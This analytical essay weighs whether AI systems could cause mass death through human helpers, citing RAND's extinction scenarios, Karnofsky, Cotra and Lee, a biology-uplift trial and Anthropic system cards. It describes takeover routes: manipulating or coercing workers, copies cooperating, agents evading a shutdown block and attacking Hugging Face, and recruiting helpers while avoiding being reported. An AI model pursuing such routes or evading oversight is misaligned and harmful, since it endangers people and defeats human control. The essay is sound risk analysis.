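The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a capable enough AI system could kill on a huge scale without a body, because people and machines would act for it. They make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and on a page of its online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*. A system with internet access, they write, could do whatever a hacker or a remote employee can do. It could pay, trick or blackmail people, or ask them for help, as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also take control of robots. A superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human, might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

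They add that people respond strongly even to software that isn't trying to recruit them. Many users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter them, and hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that existed only in a language model's output. But complaining online or going to a parade takes very little effort, and neither is much like helping a stranger to kill.

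Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the system wouldn't have to be cleverer than people, because so many copies of it could run at once. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The same amount of computation could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for one year, which is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation given by the central estimate in the forecast he was using. At that central estimate there would be about 30 million copies, still over 10 times the size of the US armed forces.

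Both versions explain why an AI system wouldn't need a body, but they don't show that it wouldn't need people. Paying, tricking and blackmailing are all ways of getting someone else to act, and a laboratory assistant who follows a machine's instructions is still a human intermediary.

### Which premises have evidence behind them?

The argument needs at least five things to be true, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

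- The system can do skilled work for months without help. Agents have broken into companies by themselves, but those attacks took days. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, still couldn't run a profitable vending machine. Models have improved since.
- It can get money and helpers. Agents can hire people online, though most of the jobs on RentAHuman went unfilled.
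- Its copies work together. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and only a small minority seem to have refused.
- It can keep running when people try to stop it. OpenAI's agents got back online after a block, but they were still on computers that OpenAI could switch off. No known system has secured servers of its own.
- It aims at mass death, or at something that would lead to it. Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument. None of the incidents of 2026 shows such an aim.

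Cooperation between copies therefore has the best evidence, and the last two premises have almost none. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The summer's break-ins came after that judgement but don't overturn it, because people ended every one of them.

Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe can't answer this question. Axios lists figures ranging from 10–20 per cent (the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.99 per cent (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Some people who give such figures mean extinction, while others mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton calls all such numbers, including his own, wild guesses.

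### How RAND tried to describe an extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three hoped to disprove their starting hypothesis, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

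Of the three scenarios examined, nuclear war was judged the least likely to kill everyone. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would very probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed, because humans are so numerous and spread out.

RAND could not rule out extinction by disease, but it would be difficult to cause. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. Isolated communities would also cut themselves off once they heard about the outbreak, so an AI system would have to find and kill them separately.

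The third scenario was deliberately heating the planet with gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. Vermeer's team concluded that enough of these gases could leave people nowhere to live. But someone would have to make a few hundred million tonnes of them while evading international monitoring. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" but saying that AI's part in it was unclear.

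In all three scenarios, the team judged that a system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

If any one of the four were missing, the attempt would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps by accident, so he considers extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible.

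RAND's conclusion is less comforting than it sounds, because extinction is such a demanding test. A disease that killed one person in a hundred would leave over eight billion people alive, but it would kill about 82 million, as many as 195 years of homicides at the present rate. RAND doubts extinction because people are numerous, scattered and adaptable, but that doesn't rule out deaths on this scale, or what Karnofsky counts as humanity's defeat, in which the survivors are enslaved or contained.

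A superintelligent system might also use a method RAND never considered, though nobody can estimate the risk from a method they can't describe. RAND did consider combinations of attacks, and noted that a less lethal disease could still lead to extinction if another attack followed it. The list of four requirements is the most useful part of the work because it separates the steps that software might manage alone from those that depend on people.

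### Who would keep the computers running?

The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet today, because a system that killed the people who run power stations would lose its electricity. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that if this happened in a society like ours, the AI would soon stop running too.

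Chips last about five to seven years, so a system could put off replacing them, but many power stations need fuel and repairs much sooner. The people who make advanced chips work in a few specialised companies around the world, and much of what they know isn't written down. A system could try to learn these skills before attacking, but it would have to practise them, and people could notice an AI running its own chip factory far more easily than they could detect a hidden motive.

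This protection would disappear with what Cotra calls "self-sufficient AI", a population of AI systems with the mines, factories and robots it would need to keep growing if every human died. She thinks it could arrive within five years and probably will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years, and his middle estimate is fifty years. They explain their reasons in a conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*.

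Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how many robots it would take. Cotra speaks of millions, and Lee of 100 million to a billion. If shipments of humanoid robots doubled every year from about 13,000 in 2025, they would pass 3 million a year in 2033 and 100 million a year in 2038. At that rate, Cotra's ten years would be long enough to produce the number of robots she has in mind, but not the number Lee does.

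Lee doubts that such a trend has begun. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow isn't worth buying, and it is usually cheaper to let a simple machine do 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Those people are also scattered, because each has to be where the work is, such as at a mine in Chile. Cotra replies that the robots' main weakness is their software, which is improving quickly, and that chip factories are so profitable that companies will train AI on the skills Lee thinks are hard to pass on.

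I find Lee more persuasive on robots, because companies in several industries have been slow to turn working prototypes into reliable fleets. Cotra and Lee also discuss a route that doesn't need humanoid robots, in which very capable systems invent tiny self-copying machines. Past experience with delivery robots is weak evidence about that route.

### A slow handover, or no wish to survive

People might also hand over the upkeep themselves. In Karnofsky's default scenario, companies put AI in charge of more and more of the economy because it is profitable, and the systems behave well until they no longer need anyone's permission. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies how people could lose their ability to shape the future, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no single dramatic moment when this happens. Such a handover would remove the protection without AI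 systems having to seize any factories.

A system might also take control while it still depended on people. Cotra thinks it could manipulate or coerce workers into maintaining it. Lee agrees that people wearing cameras and earpieces could in theory do the physical work under an AI's direction, though he hopes they would refuse. The need for upkeep therefore gives a system a reason not to kill the workers it relies on, but no reason to leave them free or to spare everyone else.

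The upkeep argument also assumes that the system plans ahead and wants to survive the attack. AI Impacts points out that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power. But it could still cause a disaster through an error, or because a person told it to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy an imaginary scorer, and there is no sign that they considered how the attack might affect their own future. A human operator who wanted to die along with everyone else also wouldn't care whether the power stations kept running.

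### Is laboratory skill still a barrier?

A small number of helpers might do the most damage with disease, so it matters how much AI can help someone without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this so far. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

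Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it.

So few people finished that the comparison provides little information about AI's effect. The data are compatible with any effect from cutting the completion rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have missed the effect about two times in three. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

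The participants' habits suggest why AI's help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one. The models also gave wrong answers that a beginner couldn't recognise. Two in five of the participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. But people who used AI more didn't do better on the task where the researchers could check this.

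These figures do not measure the risk from a real attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than it would be outside the study. But the participants had only a few hours a day and four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models are also now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

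Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too much on the idea that a lack of hands-on skill will stop attackers. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn alone, which would not be visible in an average over 153 paid volunteers. But making explosives is different from working with living organisms, and determined attackers have also failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with them. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

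### What Anthropic reports about newer models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, which describes the model's abilities and the tests used to assess them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and another, called CB-2, for help with new ones. According to an outside digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, Anthropic thought the model had likely crossed the threshold for known weapons because it could give specific information useful even to experts.

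Anthropic assessed its own newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, and concluded that it could not replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, notes that this judgement relies on tests that need a lot of human work, and that the latest automated test it knew of for this threshold dated from May.

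ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could help a team a lot and still not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this release describes two versions of one model. Fable 5.1, the public version, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology. The help ordinary users can get from it therefore depends partly on whether those safeguards work, and the intruder in Mexico got past Claude's safeguards.

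Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 addresses whether a model might have harmful aims of its own. It says the company assessed an earlier public model, Fable 5, as posing very low risk and found no new cause for concern in Opus 5. This is some evidence that RAND's first requirement is not met, though only for these models.

Both weapons thresholds measure how much a model helps people. A model could cross them and still need somebody to go into the laboratory.

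### One helper or many?

Some steps towards mass death need far more people than others. The numbers below are rough judgements, except for the last row, which is a guess by Cotra.

| Step | Who has to help at present | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting power or hospitals through their computers | Possibly nobody | 0 |
| Laboratory work on a disease | People with access and skill | One or a few |
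| Launching nuclear weapons | Officials and officers, willing or deceived | Several |
| Making gases on the scale RAND describes | Workers in chemical plants and transport | Thousands |
| Keeping AI systems running afterwards | Workers in power, mining, chips and repair | Tens of millions |

Only the first step could plausibly happen today with no human intermediary, and such attacks have caused few known deaths. A very long nationwide blackout could kill far more people, but it would also cut power to many of the computers running the attacking agents.

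Each extra helper may refuse, fail or talk, so a plan that needs thousands would be very hard to keep secret. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI systems depend on, because once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few defectors or coerced workers might be enough.

An agent could more easily recruit for a plan that needs one willing helper than for one that needs a hundred. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to help with something terrible. An agent that approached 1,000 strangers would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one helper, but it would have to approach about 100,000 to find a hundred. If one person in 100 would report the approach, the chance that none of the 1,000 strangers did so would be about 1 in 23,000. Recruiting even one helper is therefore risky for the agent, provided that someone takes the reports seriously.

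The agent avoids that risk if the helper comes to it. Someone who already wants to kill many people and asks an AI system for instructions doesn't need recruiting. He is both the operator and the intermediary, and he has no colleague to object. That leaves people outside the plan to stop him, such as a supplier who asks what an order is for or a laboratory manager who wonders why he is working at night.
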